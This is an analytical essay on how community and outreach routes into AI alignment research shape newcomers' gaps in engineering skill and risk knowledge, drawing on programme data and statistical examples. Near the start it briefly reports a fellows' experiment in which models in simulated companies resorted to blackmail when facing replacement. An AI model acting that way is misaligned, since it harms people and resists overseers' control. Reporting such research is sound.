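# How recruitment routes shape the skill gaps of newcomers to AI alignment research

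## How do people come to work on alignment?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and on detecting when they do not. The fear is that a very capable system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that its developers might not notice the fault in time. Most of the work today is experimental. Researchers train models, put them in situations where they might misbehave, look inside them for the causes and test remedies. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and policy. Most programmes that bring in newcomers serve the whole field, so their figures rarely cover alignment separately.

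Alignment research calls for two kinds of competence. Engineering skill is the ability to write, run and debug machine-learning code and experiments, alone and in the large codebases that research teams share. Risk context is knowing why advanced AI might cause catastrophe, which failures researchers fear, and how a given piece of research bears on them. One experiment by research fellows at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called for both. The fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Anthropic's page for prospective fellows reports that models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. The team needed engineering skill to build the simulated companies, run every model through them and check that strange results were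 not bugs. It also needed enough risk context to know that the threat of replacement was worth simulating, since a system that resists shutdown is one of the oldest worries in the field. A research team clearly needs both kinds of competence, but it is less clear that every member does.

Mission alignment is how strongly the wish to reduce AI risk motivates a person. It differs from risk context, though the two are easy to confuse. A well-read sceptic has plenty of context but little mission alignment, and an anxious beginner may have the reverse.

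### Two routes

The community route runs through student groups, reading courses, forums and job boards whose members already worry about AI risk. A fairly typical recruit might be a second-year computer science student at an American university who first comes into contact with this community through a poster, a talk, or a conversation with someone who runs the local AI safety group. This takes some luck, since only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a 2026 appeal for founders. She then joins the group's introductory reading course. The course at MAIA, MIT's student group, meets once a week for eight weeks, with about ten people and two facilitators. MAIA provides dinner and sets no work between meetings.

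Many people stop at this point. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026) reports that the initiative's technical reading groups shrank to about half their starting size. If our student carries on, she probably takes an online course next and then applies to a bootcamp, a short taught course in technical skills. ML4Good (2026), whose bootcamps last nine days and take about 20 people, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a university or online course. After the bootcamp she tries for a fellowship, which means some months of supervised research under a mentor. (Student groups also call their reading courses fellowships.) A job may follow, sometimes at the mentor's organisation.

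Newcomers can get involved quickly. One Georgia Tech organiser had dinner with a newcomer named Parv on a Tuesday night, and within about a week Parv was helping to run the group. He went on to a fellowship called Astra and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, though that is not a research post. The Seeding Initiative's founders write that it is not uncommon for strong students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months, but they are recruiting and give no count. They also cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common career influence. The survey covered only people already working in the field, so it cannot show how many others joined a group and left.

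The outreach route brings in people who trained in machine learning or software before anyone approached them about AI risk. An experienced engineer might receive a paper from a former colleague who now works on a safety team, or come across an advertisement. New graduates see similar advertisements on careers pages. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice from an engineering school, lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement, along with an interest in reducing catastrophic risk. The experienced engineer can already build things but lacks an overview of the field. The page for BlueDot Impact's free online course, *Technical AI Safety*, has a section for such people that presents the course as "the on-ramp" from industry. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a post on a personal site, one software engineer wrote that the course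 opened up whole areas they had never engaged with seriously, including threat models and approaches to evaluation.

An engineer who has never trained a neural network can learn on Saturdays through TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator. It takes professionals and students in the Asia-Pacific region through a 14-week bootcamp curriculum alongside full-time work or study. The next step is to apply for a fellowship. Anthropic launched its own in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. According to the announcement, it aimed to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research, and candidates new to the field had equal standing if they had exceptional technical ability and a genuine interest in safe AI.

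Moving into AI safety can be hard even for experienced professionals. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports that thirteen people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called it the most complicated career change they had made. They came from law, policy, operations, consulting and communications as well as technology, so this is only partial evidence about engineers.

Many people mix the two routes. Of the roughly 58 people the Georgia Tech group admitted to its technical reading course in autumn 2025, 9 were doctoral students and 13 were not students at all. ARENA, a London bootcamp, advertises in channels that people already interested in AI safety tend to read, including the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Yet 12 of the 26 people who finished its summer 2026 course held or were working towards doctorates, and the cohort's expertise ranged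 from epidemiology to particle physics (ARENA, 2026). A particle physicist who finds ARENA on that job board has come by the community route but already has a lot of technical training. Eight of the 26 had come from AI safety work or fellowships and wanted to deepen their knowledge of machine learning.

### The main programmes in 2026

BlueDot Impact offers the most open route into alignment work. Its entry course, *AGI Strategy*, is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, with reading, writing and online discussion in groups of about eight. The organisers say they do not care about applicants' CVs and that they have trained 12,000 people across their courses. The technical course takes 30 hours in the same format. Applicants need to know roughly how developers train a language model, which BlueDot offers to teach them in two hours beforehand.

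University groups vary much more. Their reading courses last several weeks and usually require little beyond curiosity, although the larger groups turn some applicants away. Georgia Tech's group received 150 applications for about 58 technical places in autumn, then accepted 68 of 88 applicants in spring. It has between 50 and 100 active members, more than 15 of whom have moved into paid fellowships or full-time roles since its previous update.

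The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is the best-known technical bootcamp. Its ninth run, in October and November 2026, was to last four to five weeks in London with about 30 places. ARENA (2026) requires good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and tests applicants with a coding assessment and an interview. Applicants should also care about AI safety and have some idea of how they might contribute. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on the inner workings of language models, on reinforcement learning and on evaluations, and finish with a one-week project. The programme pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend.

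Many people do their first research project through SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which is remote and part-time, lasts three months and takes 5 to 20 hours a week. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and required no previous research experience, though individual mentors may want particular skills. The autumn 2025 round had 80 projects and, according to Kairos, which runs SPAR, 309 participants in 55 countries. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that technical applicants work through the curriculum of the ARENA bootcamp to improve their chances, so the programme partly presupposes bootcamp material even though it is open to beginners.

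MATS, originally the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars program and now Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is probably the benchmark for other fellowships. The summer 2026 cohort ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager, who checks on progress and helps with stalled projects. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that machine-learning experience was helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows had come from mathematics, physics, policy or security studies. In autumn 2026, MATS added a third yearly cohort, which lasts ten weeks.

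The Anthropic Fellows programme now lasts four months. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, each with a mentor from the company and about $15,000 a month of computing power. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, publications or machine-learning experience. Over 35% of past fellows have since joined the company full-time.

### How selective the field has become

The phrase "not required" can mislead, because MATS has become much harder to enter. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who began the process, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The programme grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors on MATS's *Summer 2022* page to 98 fellows and 57 mentors on MATS's *Summer 2025* page, but the number of applicants grew much faster. For summer 2026, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts* (2026) reports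 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers, or a little over 5%. This is lower than the comparable 7% for summer 2025, so the programme has continued to get harder to enter, though less abruptly than before.

In the MATS selection process for summer 2026, a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up half the score, technical execution (machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics) 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 of the top scorers could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. In an analysis of its own selection, MATS (2026) also describes a separate score for an applicant's "theory of change", their account of how research would reduce the risk, and calls it an effective screen that takes few resources.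 MATS therefore does look for risk context when selecting applicants, but the main score for experimental work has no separate category for it.

Other programmes have changed in the same way. ARENA received 571 applications in summer 2026, up from about 370 for the previous run, and made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both figures). SPAR is easier to enter, at least for people who apply to many projects. In autumn 2025, it accepted 33% of people who applied to between six and ten projects, compared with 13% of those who applied to one or two.

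*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a spring review of about three years of posts on hiring and training, is the best single source on the field as a whole. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026 and that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance figures come from the writer's own research, which was unpublished at the time. The graduate count may include some people twice, since a student could do SPAR in spring and MATS in summer, but even allowing generously for this, it is large for a small field. The review treats fellowships as the default way for researchers to enter the field, and reports that many take fewer people than they have room for.

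### The two alleged gaps

MATS has also supplied the terms people use to discuss what kind of researcher a programme should produce. Its *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), which drew on 31 interviews, sorted researchers into three types. Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, uses the same three types.

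- An Iterator is a fast experimenter, who develops a research agenda through experiments and analysis.
- A Connector originates research directions, and often founds an organisation to pursue them.
- An Amplifier manages people or communicates, and so helps a research team to grow.

The definitions of the types do not require Connectors to come from reading groups or Iterators to come from industry.

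The common complaint about newcomers is that the community route brings in people who know the arguments but cannot build, while the outreach route brings in people who can build but do not know why the work matters. A testable version is that people from the community route have, on average, less engineering skill and more risk context than people from the outreach route.

Few people describe the gaps of both outreach recruits and those who come through the community. On outreach, BlueDot Impact spoke with more than ten hiring managers in 2026 and concluded that "the biggest barrier for capable talent entering the field is context". *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* does not attribute that sentence to any of the managers, and it then recommends BlueDot's own course as the remedy. On the community, the Georgia Tech organisers admit that graduates of their reading course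 generally fall short of the bar for fellowships like MATS, but they do not say whether the trouble is code, research experience or something else.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* comes closest to describing both gaps, in engineering skill and in knowledge of alignment, with the remark that the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". But the remark concerns senior operations staff, who run an organisation's finances, hiring and logistics, and the writer calls it anecdotal. It also describes different qualities, since a junior candidate may be an excellent programmer. An "unaligned" manager can know the case for AI risk well and not be moved by it.

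## How can a recruitment route leave a gap in the people it brings?

To come through a recruitment route, someone has to hear of the field, decide to apply, get in, learn what the course or job teaches, and stay. A gap can open at any of these steps. Some steps leave people with less of a skill than they might have had, while others change only which people an observer sees, so a gap can appear without anyone's skills changing. The difference matters because a bootcamp can teach a missing skill but can't fix a gap that comes only from who is observed.

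In a similar theory from organisational psychology, Benjamin Schneider argued in the 1980s that organisations attract, select and retain people who are more and more alike. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, add that employers often cause this by relying on the same universities, tests and cut-off scores. A research field is less tightly organised than a single employer, but the stages of attraction, selection and retention apply to it fairly well.

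### Who hears of the field

In May 2023 Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the programme advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack workspaces, on the job boards of 80,000 Hours and of an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and on two AI risk forums. A good engineer at a bank who followed none of these would probably never have heard of MATS. Kidd wanted more senior researchers, but MATS relied on the wider community to reach them, and he doubted that the community was doing so. For summer 2023 MATS also tried Twitter and a popular YouTube channel. It expected somewhat weaker applicants from these sources and had not yet seen many.

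People already in the field describe similar routes into it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving, gives the counts from the 2023 survey of career influences that the Seeding Initiative cited. Asked to name their top four influences without prompting, 82 of 329 people listed a university group and 66 listed 80,000 Hours. The grantmaker warns that the answers may be skewed because the foundation funds much of the capacity-building work and drew its respondents partly from organisations that do it. Most of the influences also date from 2020 to 2022.

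A recruitment route may leave a gap by reaching people who already lack a skill. If this were the main mechanism, the gaps would already appear in application forms, before any programme had selected or taught anyone, and would differ by route. *Recruiting Sources and Posthire Outcomes for Job Applicants and New Hires* (1993) studied nurses who applied for jobs as well as those who were hired, and found that different sources reached people with different amounts of experience and education. Experience and education predicted how well a nurse later performed, but the source was unrelated to performance, so differences between applicants from different routes may not persist into their work.

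### Who chooses to apply

Joining a programme can demand more of some people than of others. Kidd wrote that MATS deliberately made itself less attractive than comparable industry programmes. Its grants were well below what the median participant could earn in an industry internship, the application demanded serious engagement with questions about AI safety, and participants needed background knowledge equivalent to an introductory course. A student who had just finished such a course had already done most of the preparation, whereas an experienced engineer had to do the reading from scratch and take a larger pay cut.

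So the engineers who applied were probably more motivated than engineers in general, and many capable ones stayed away. If so, engineers who applied would show much stronger mission alignment than engineers who knew about the programme but did not apply. Measuring this difference would require surveying people who never applied, which programmes have no obvious reason to do.

Applicants can also decide whether to apply based on how they expect to be judged. The medical school in Hamburg publishes extensive information about its natural-science test. As *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* points out, a candidate with poor school grades knows that only an excellent test result will compensate, while a candidate with very good grades needs only a decent one. If candidates judge their chances well, strong grades and strong test results will tend to come from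 different applicants even before the school rejects anyone.

The evidence that people sort themselves by taste is weaker than the evidence that they sort themselves by what they have the money and time to do. Bretz and colleagues measured fourteen psychological needs in students near graduation, showed them videotaped interviews with two invented employers, and had them accept a job with one. One employer rewarded individual achievement and the other rewarded collective effort. Students who chose different employers differed only in their need for achievement. The study tested personality, not skill, and every student had both offers, which is not how most people choose a job. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a short university summary, notes that "attraction" may partly depend on who has access at all. Access seems to explain the MATS case better, since the barriers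 there were money and reading time.

### Who gets in

A programme can require some knowledge of AI risk and then rank everyone who has it on technical ability. MATS came close to this in 2023. It required an introductory background in AI risk, and its mentors generally picked technically strong people already working in machine learning. The median participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Selecting people this way should produce a group who all know the arguments about risk reasonably well and can nearly all do technical work, even though most of them came through community channels.

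A route can also leave a gap by letting strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Most selection with several criteria probably works like this to some degree, because a reader who is impressed by an applicant's code will forgive a vague paragraph on AI risk. The people who get in then look like specialists, even when the skills are unrelated among applicants. The second worked example below shows how large this effect can be.

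### What the route teaches and rewards

A recruitment route can leave a gap by developing some skills and not others. A reading group like MAIA's, with no work between meetings, teaches its members a good deal about AI risk but gives them no practice at working out why a training run failed. An industry job, such as engineering at a payments company, gives people practice at writing working code but no reason to explain why a model might behave well only while it is being watched.

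Still, either route can teach more than one thing. A month into the in-person phase, every MATS participant in 2023 had to submit a plan naming the threat they were addressing and explaining how the project would help, so an engineer with little background got some practice in thinking about risk. The community route can teach engineering too. The Coefficient Giving post quotes Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker there, who found the AI safety community as a student at Harvard, learned practical machine learning from a researcher he met, and was then offered a teaching post at a bootcamp with three weeks to learn the material. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, was given a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He first came to the field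 through the community route, but he had the training of an outreach recruit by the time he applied anywhere. Coefficient Giving chose these cases as successes, so they don't show how common such paths are.

If a route's teaching causes a gap, the gap should widen the longer people spend on the route. Testing the same people at the start and end of a year would show whether it does. Comparing beginners with veterans would not be enough, because the veterans are the ones who liked the route and stayed.

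### Who stays

Who leaves a group can distort the picture as much as who enters it. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) discusses a study that has followed families in the Avon area of England since the early 1990s. Heavier mothers were more likely to drop out, and so, among smokers, were those who smoked more. Mothers who were heavy and smoked a lot were therefore especially likely to leave. This dropout alone would make weight and smoking look more negatively related among the remaining mothers than they are in the population.

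The direction of the bias depends on how each trait affects staying. Suppose engineering skill helps people stay in alignment research by getting them a job, and commitment to the mission helps by making a modest salary bearable. People with neither will leave, and those who stay will tend to have one or the other. But good engineers also get better offers elsewhere. If those offers have the stronger effect, the engineers who stay will mostly be the committed ones, and skill and commitment will seem to go together. UK Biobank, a large health study, is likely to have the same kind of bias. Smokers were less likely to join and people with qualifications more likely, so smokers in the study should look better qualified than smokers in general.

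*How to hire smarter than the market* (2020), an essay with a toy model of recruitment, argues that candidates who are excellent at everything have so many options that an ordinary employer may never get them. The employer is left with people who are good enough to hire but not good enough to be hired away, and among them the apparent trade-off between skills is even steeper.

### Pooling two different groups

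The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a field takes in 100 people through the community and 100 through outreach. Of the community entrants, 80% have risk context and 25% have strong engineering skill. Of the outreach entrants, 10% have risk context and 80% have strong engineering skill. Within each route the two traits are independent, so a community entrant with risk context is as likely to have strong engineering skill as one without it.

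| Route | Both | Only risk context | Only engineering skill | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Outreach | 8 | 2 | 72 | 18 |
| Together | 28 | 62 | 77 | 33 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no traits is called phi. It is the product of the two matching cells (both, neither) minus the product of the two mismatched cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals. Here 90 people have risk context and 110 do not, while 105 have engineering skill and 95 do not:

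phi = (28 × 33 − 62 × 77) / √(90 × 110 × 105 × 95) = −3,850 / 9,937 ≈ −0.39

Within each route in this example, the correlation between having risk context and being able to build is exactly zero, so knowing the arguments does not make a person a worse engineer. But the routes do differ in the way the complaint alleges, and across all 200 people, 31% of those with risk context can build, against 70% of those without it. A manager who didn't know which route each person had taken might wrongly conclude that the two skills compete, perhaps because reading takes time away from coding.

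The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) lists this as Yule's Association Paradox, in which two things are unrelated within every group but related when the groups are combined. Its example is that people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but the association disappears among people who drank the same amount. The pattern appears only if the groups differ on both traits. If the two routes brought equally good engineers, the pooled correlation would be zero, however much the routes differed in risk context.

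### Admitting on a total score

The next example leaves out recruitment routes. Each applicant has a score X for engineering skill and a score Y for risk context, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The programme admits the 10% of applicants with the highest X + Y. These assumptions are also invented, but the result follows from them exactly.

1. Let S = X + Y be an applicant's total and D = X − Y the difference between the two skills. Both have variance 2. Their covariance is the variance of X minus the variance of Y, which is 0, and for jointly normal variables that means S and D are independent.
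2. The programme looks only at S, so admission leaves the spread of D alone. Among admitted people D still has variance 2.
3. Admission squeezes S severely. The cut-off lies a = 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the average person beyond it lies m = 1.755 standard deviations above. The variance of a normal variable cut off in this way shrinks by the factor 1 + am − m², or about 0.169. So S now has variance 0.338.
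4. Since X = (S + D)/2 and Y = (S − D)/2, the covariance of X and Y is (0.338 − 2)/4 = −0.416, and each has variance (0.338 + 2)/4 = 0.585. The correlation is −0.416/0.585, or about −0.71.

Admitted people have similar combined scores, so those with more of one skill usually have less of the other. This is Berkson's paradox, which Joseph Berkson described in hospital data in 1946. The standard treatment for admissions, *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022), distinguishes it from range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when only high scorers are observed. The difference is that letting one strength offset another creates a negative correlation even when the admitted group covers most of the range of scores. In a real case at Hamburg, the school's procedure excluded applicants who were low on both grades and the science test, which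 produced a strong negative correlation between the two among those admitted.

The admitted people still average 1.24 standard deviations above the applicant mean on both skills. People who complain that the admitted engineers lack risk context are comparing them with others who were admitted, not with the applicants who were rejected.

The figure of −0.71 is at the strong end of what real selection would produce. Huber and colleagues simulated ten million applicants with four criteria and admitted the top 10%. The correlation between the test score and the other three criteria was only −0.25, because the trade-off was spread across four criteria. Noise also weakens the correlation. If each score in the two-skill example contained as much error as signal, the correlation between the true skills would weaken to −0.26. If the two skills had a correlation of 0.3 among applicants, the correlation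 among those admitted would be −0.52, and it would take a correlation of 0.71 among applicants to cancel the effect completely. If the best 1% of applicants went elsewhere, the correlation among the rest of the admitted group would strengthen to −0.86.

Admission alone cannot make the two routes differ. If the applicants from both start out alike, each route will supply both kinds of specialist in equal numbers. But if applicants differ in one skill, admission can create a difference in the other. Suppose that community applicants score one standard deviation higher on risk context, that the routes are equal in engineering skill, and that equal numbers apply. A programme that takes the top 10% by total score will admit outreach entrants who average 1.50 on engineering and community entrants who average only 1.08, because higher risk-context scores get some of the weaker engineers from the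 community route admitted. Someone who saw only the admitted people would find outreach entrants weaker on risk context and community entrants weaker on engineering, although the engineering gap did not exist among applicants.

### Scarce skills and junior people

A simpler explanation, which depends on neither routes nor selection, is that most newcomers are junior and juniors lack most skills. Suppose that one newcomer in five has strong engineering skill, one in five has good risk context, and the two are unrelated. Of every 100 newcomers, 4 will have both, 32 will have exactly one and 64 will have neither. A manager who wants both will meet eight people with only one for every person who fits, and will naturally remember the promising candidates who were missing one thing. "She knows the arguments but can't build" would then accurately describe many people, whether or not they had ever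 attended a reading group.

Someone who has spent ten years in research has had time to acquire both skills, so experience should make the two more likely to occur together. If scarcity alone explains the gap, their correlation among all applicants should therefore be zero or mildly positive.

A gap can also look like an effect of the route when the missing skill is just rare. Student groups recruit students and the outreach route recruits people with jobs, so student groups will seem short of engineers because their members are younger. A fair comparison is between people at the same stage, such as a final-year student from a reading group and one who answered an advertisement. Rarity explains even more easily why people recruited through outreach seem to know little about AI risk, since few people of any age know much about it unless they have gone looking for it.

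### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be true at once, but taken singly they predict different things.

| Observation | Routes bring different people | Admission trades one skill for the other | Both skills are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation among all applicants, including rejected ones | Negative | About zero | Zero or mildly positive |
| The same correlation within one route | About zero | About zero | Zero or mildly positive |
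| Correlation among admitted people within one route | About zero | Clearly negative | Zero or mildly positive |
| Average skills by route, for applicants at the same career stage | Different on both | The same | The same |

The most useful data would come from rejected applicants. Huber and colleagues had to simulate because nobody knows how rejected students would have done if admitted. The question here is much easier because it concerns the skills applicants had when they applied. A programme that scores coding and risk context separately already has both scores for everyone it rejected, and it could publish the correlation between them before and after selection without naming anyone. Different assessors should give the two scores, though, because a reader impressed by one answer tends to score the next one generously.

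Changes in selectivity offer another check. If MATS had admitted applicants on the total of two skills, the fall in its acceptance rate from 33% in 2022 to about 7% in 2025 would have moved the correlation between them among its fellows from about −0.56 to −0.74, even if the applicants had stayed the same. A programme that opens a new advertising channel, as MATS did with YouTube, can also compare the applicants from each channel directly.

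Even complete application records would miss people who heard of a programme but never applied, and people who joined the field and left. To study the first group, someone would have to give the same short coding test and questions on AI risk to a student group's mailing list and to a sample of engineers nobody had yet approached. To study the second, a programme would have to keep in touch with people who quit and ask what skills they had when they left.

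## Do the two routes deliver the gaps blamed on them?

No programme seems to have published a comparison of applicants from the two routes at the same career stage, and most existing evidence covers only one route. The evidence on the community route includes interviews with employers and funders, and figures that courses and student groups keep about their own members. The evidence on the outreach route includes interviews and surveys of machine-learning researchers, most of whom worked outside AI safety.

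### The surplus of would-be Connectors

MATS's 2024 report on talent needs contains one version of the complaint about the community route. That winter and spring, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for it, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. Few organisations wanted to hire Connectors, the people who originate research directions. Most small organisations had grown up around one founder's ideas and needed staff to carry them out, so a second person with a different vision was of little use. Yet large numbers of applicants to MATS and similar programmes apparently hoped to be Connectors, and the team worried that the field was "potentially attracting an excess of inexperienced Connectors". One interviewee thought another person with big ideas would help only if the ideas were really good, since many of the existing "idea guys" had poor ones.

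It is hard to know how large this surplus was, because the report gives no count of would-be Connectors among MATS applicants. It also merges the anonymous interviews into a consensus, so a reader can't tell how many of the 31 people complained. The surplus differs somewhat from the gap that people blame on the community route. yams and colleagues describe most Connectors as able to design and run experiments, so someone who wants to be one may be a good programmer. The inexperienced would-be Connectors lacked a record of good ideas, which is closer to lacking research taste, the judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. The report also doesn't record how these applicants came to the field. Reading groups are a likely source, since they mostly offer practice in reasoning about AI risk, but that is a guess.

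A commenter on the report compared the exercise to asking companies how many chief executives they would like to hire. In a small organisation the founder usually does the Connector's job already, so any unmet need for Connectors would lie in organisations that don't exist yet. The writers replied that they had deliberately said little about founding new ones. The objection applies less to the funders in the sample, who could pay for new research directions. They thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within a few promising directions and fewer speculative new ones. So the surplus was probably real in 2024 relative to what employers and funders would pay for, but the field's actual needs may have been different.

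### Courses and student groups

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact* tracks the 342 people offered places on the course that year. By early 2024, 123 of them worked roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start. Of those 105, 85 had already said they wanted to work in the field when they applied. The course therefore seems mostly to have gathered people who already had strong mission alignment, and to have created it in a minority. BlueDot gives no figures on technical skill, so its data can't show whether the 85 could build anything.

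BlueDot's next published analysis is more useful because it separates participants by how they heard of the course. Adam Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared applicants who came through LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, with those who came through 80,000 Hours and those who saw a LinkedIn advertisement. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of the two routes within one programme.

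| Source | Accepted | High-quality project, among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | 0% |

A third of the LinkedIn participants dropped out, compared with 17% of all participants. The community route, unlike advertising to professionals, appears to have brought in people who could produce something, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint.

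The comparison is weak, though. BlueDot accepted very few people from LinkedIn, which Jones attributed to bad advertisements. Early figures for the next course suggested that LinkedIn spending had done at least ten times better per dollar. Projects also had to be clearly written and directly relevant to AI safety, so an engineer could submit excellent code and still score badly. Jones points out that LessWrong users are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. Time mattered too. Doctoral students produced high-quality projects 27% of the time, compared with only 6% for postdocs and professors, and technical ability is unlikely to explain that gap. Advertisements are also a cruder form of outreach than messages from former colleagues.

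Student groups report both strong and weak recruits. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, reports that the Georgia Tech group received more than 160 applications for its introductory course in 2024-25, and that mailing lists for particular subjects and degree levels gave the best return of any publicity. In the discussion below the post, an organiser estimated that fewer than about 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with the group had no previous exposure to technical research. This is one organiser's impression from a technical university, it covers only students who had asked to do research, and "exposure" might mean one term in a laboratory. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that this route mostly brings in people who have only read essays.

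The same post suggests that much of the shortfall comes from age. The organisers reckoned that a good first-year student needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. An organiser at the University of Chicago estimated that a very junior student needs three years or more to get a job at a good research organisation. A first-year student who had never heard of AI risk would presumably take just as long.

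A technical course at the University of British Columbia (UBC) is a less flattering example. Lucy and Josh, who based it on the ARENA curriculum, describe it in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Fifteen students met for four hours on seven Thursday evenings and got only halfway through the opening chapter, on the basics of neural networks, which ARENA covers in one full-time week. Groups at other universities had typically got halfway through the next chapter, but they met for eight hours a week. The UBC students were tired after a day of lectures and worked mostly alone, so 28 hours for half a week's material is slow but not alarming. They were clearly beginners at machine-learning engineering, and presumably signed up for that reason.

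The UBC group doesn't fit well with the usual assumption that community recruits know and care about the arguments. The founders had welcomed every kind of concern about AI, from extinction to deepfakes. Members who cared most about extinction then found themselves consistently outnumbered, and most of the others wanted to talk more about present-day harms. The founders also asked people on the introductory course whether they intended to pursue a career in reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The answers changed little between the first session (22 responses) and the last (16). Josh had expected strong arguments to be enough to change many students' plans, and was confused when they weren't. These students may well have learned the arguments without being moved by them, which would leave them with risk context but not much mission alignment.

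### ARENA's intakes

ARENA gives the most detailed figures on the technical background of people who come by the community route. Its staff deliberately advertise in narrow channels, including AI safety Slack workspaces and the programme's own mailing list, because they want applicants who already know something about AI safety. They then select for technical aptitude and for how likely an applicant is to work on AI safety rather than on AI development in general. The figures below come from the reports on its last three completed runs. Participants rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). PyTorch is a widely used library for building neural networks.

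| | September 2025 | January 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Over a year as professional software engineers | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Held or were pursuing doctorates | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Came from AI safety work or fellowships | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Skipped the optional week on the basics | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Own rating, neural-network basics | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
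| Own rating, PyTorch | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

Only one participant in ARENA's summer 2026 cohort was working as a software engineer on arrival, compared with seven in January, and academics and people already in AI safety took most of the places. In its summer report, ARENA describes its previous cohorts as weighted towards mid-career software engineers. That is a slight exaggeration for the two cohorts just before summer 2026, in which fewer than a quarter of participants had more than a year of professional software work.

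Participants' self-ratings fell as competition for places rose, which looks odd if the ratings measure skill. ARENA's staff do not think the summer cohort was weaker. They think it included many doctoral students from outside AI safety who were especially conscious of how much they had to learn. This is plausible, but ARENA has an interest in believing it. When the staff asked participants five weeks later how accurate their first ratings had been, most thought them broadly right, a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves, and two thought they had overrated themselves. In January, roughly equal numbers had given each of the three answers.

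The number of people who skipped ARENA's optional first week is a rough check on their self-ratings, because giving up a week of free teaching is a bigger decision than choosing a number on a scale. The week is optional for people who feel they have enough experience of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Six of 29 participants skipped it in January and only two in the summer, so the summer cohort probably had less practical experience of neural networks. But the decision still depends on participants' own judgement, and the numbers are very small. ARENA's coding-test scores would be much better evidence.

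A low PyTorch rating is also not the same as weak engineering skill. A particle physicist who has written simulation code for ten years may never have used PyTorch, and would probably learn it in weeks. A student who can't find a bug in a short program has a more basic problem. ARENA screens out such students with a coding test, so its cohorts are a poor guide to the average member of a reading group. There are also no comparable ratings from the outreach route, so we can't tell whether engineers recruited directly would rate themselves higher than 4.3.

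The strongest support for the complaint in ARENA's figures is the eight summer participants who came from AI safety work or fellowships. Some had been independent researchers, yet they all still wanted a month of basic training in machine learning. They may have been conscientious, or they may have reached a point where they could not do the work they wanted. Either way, people who take the community route can evidently start working in the field before they have learned the tools.

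The criticism of the community route is therefore only partly right. Many people in reading courses can't yet build much, but they are mostly students, and no source compares them with outsiders of the same age. People who get into ARENA can program, though they often know little about machine learning tools when they arrive. There is only weak evidence that the community route causes these gaps in engineering skill.

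### What machine-learning researchers know about alignment

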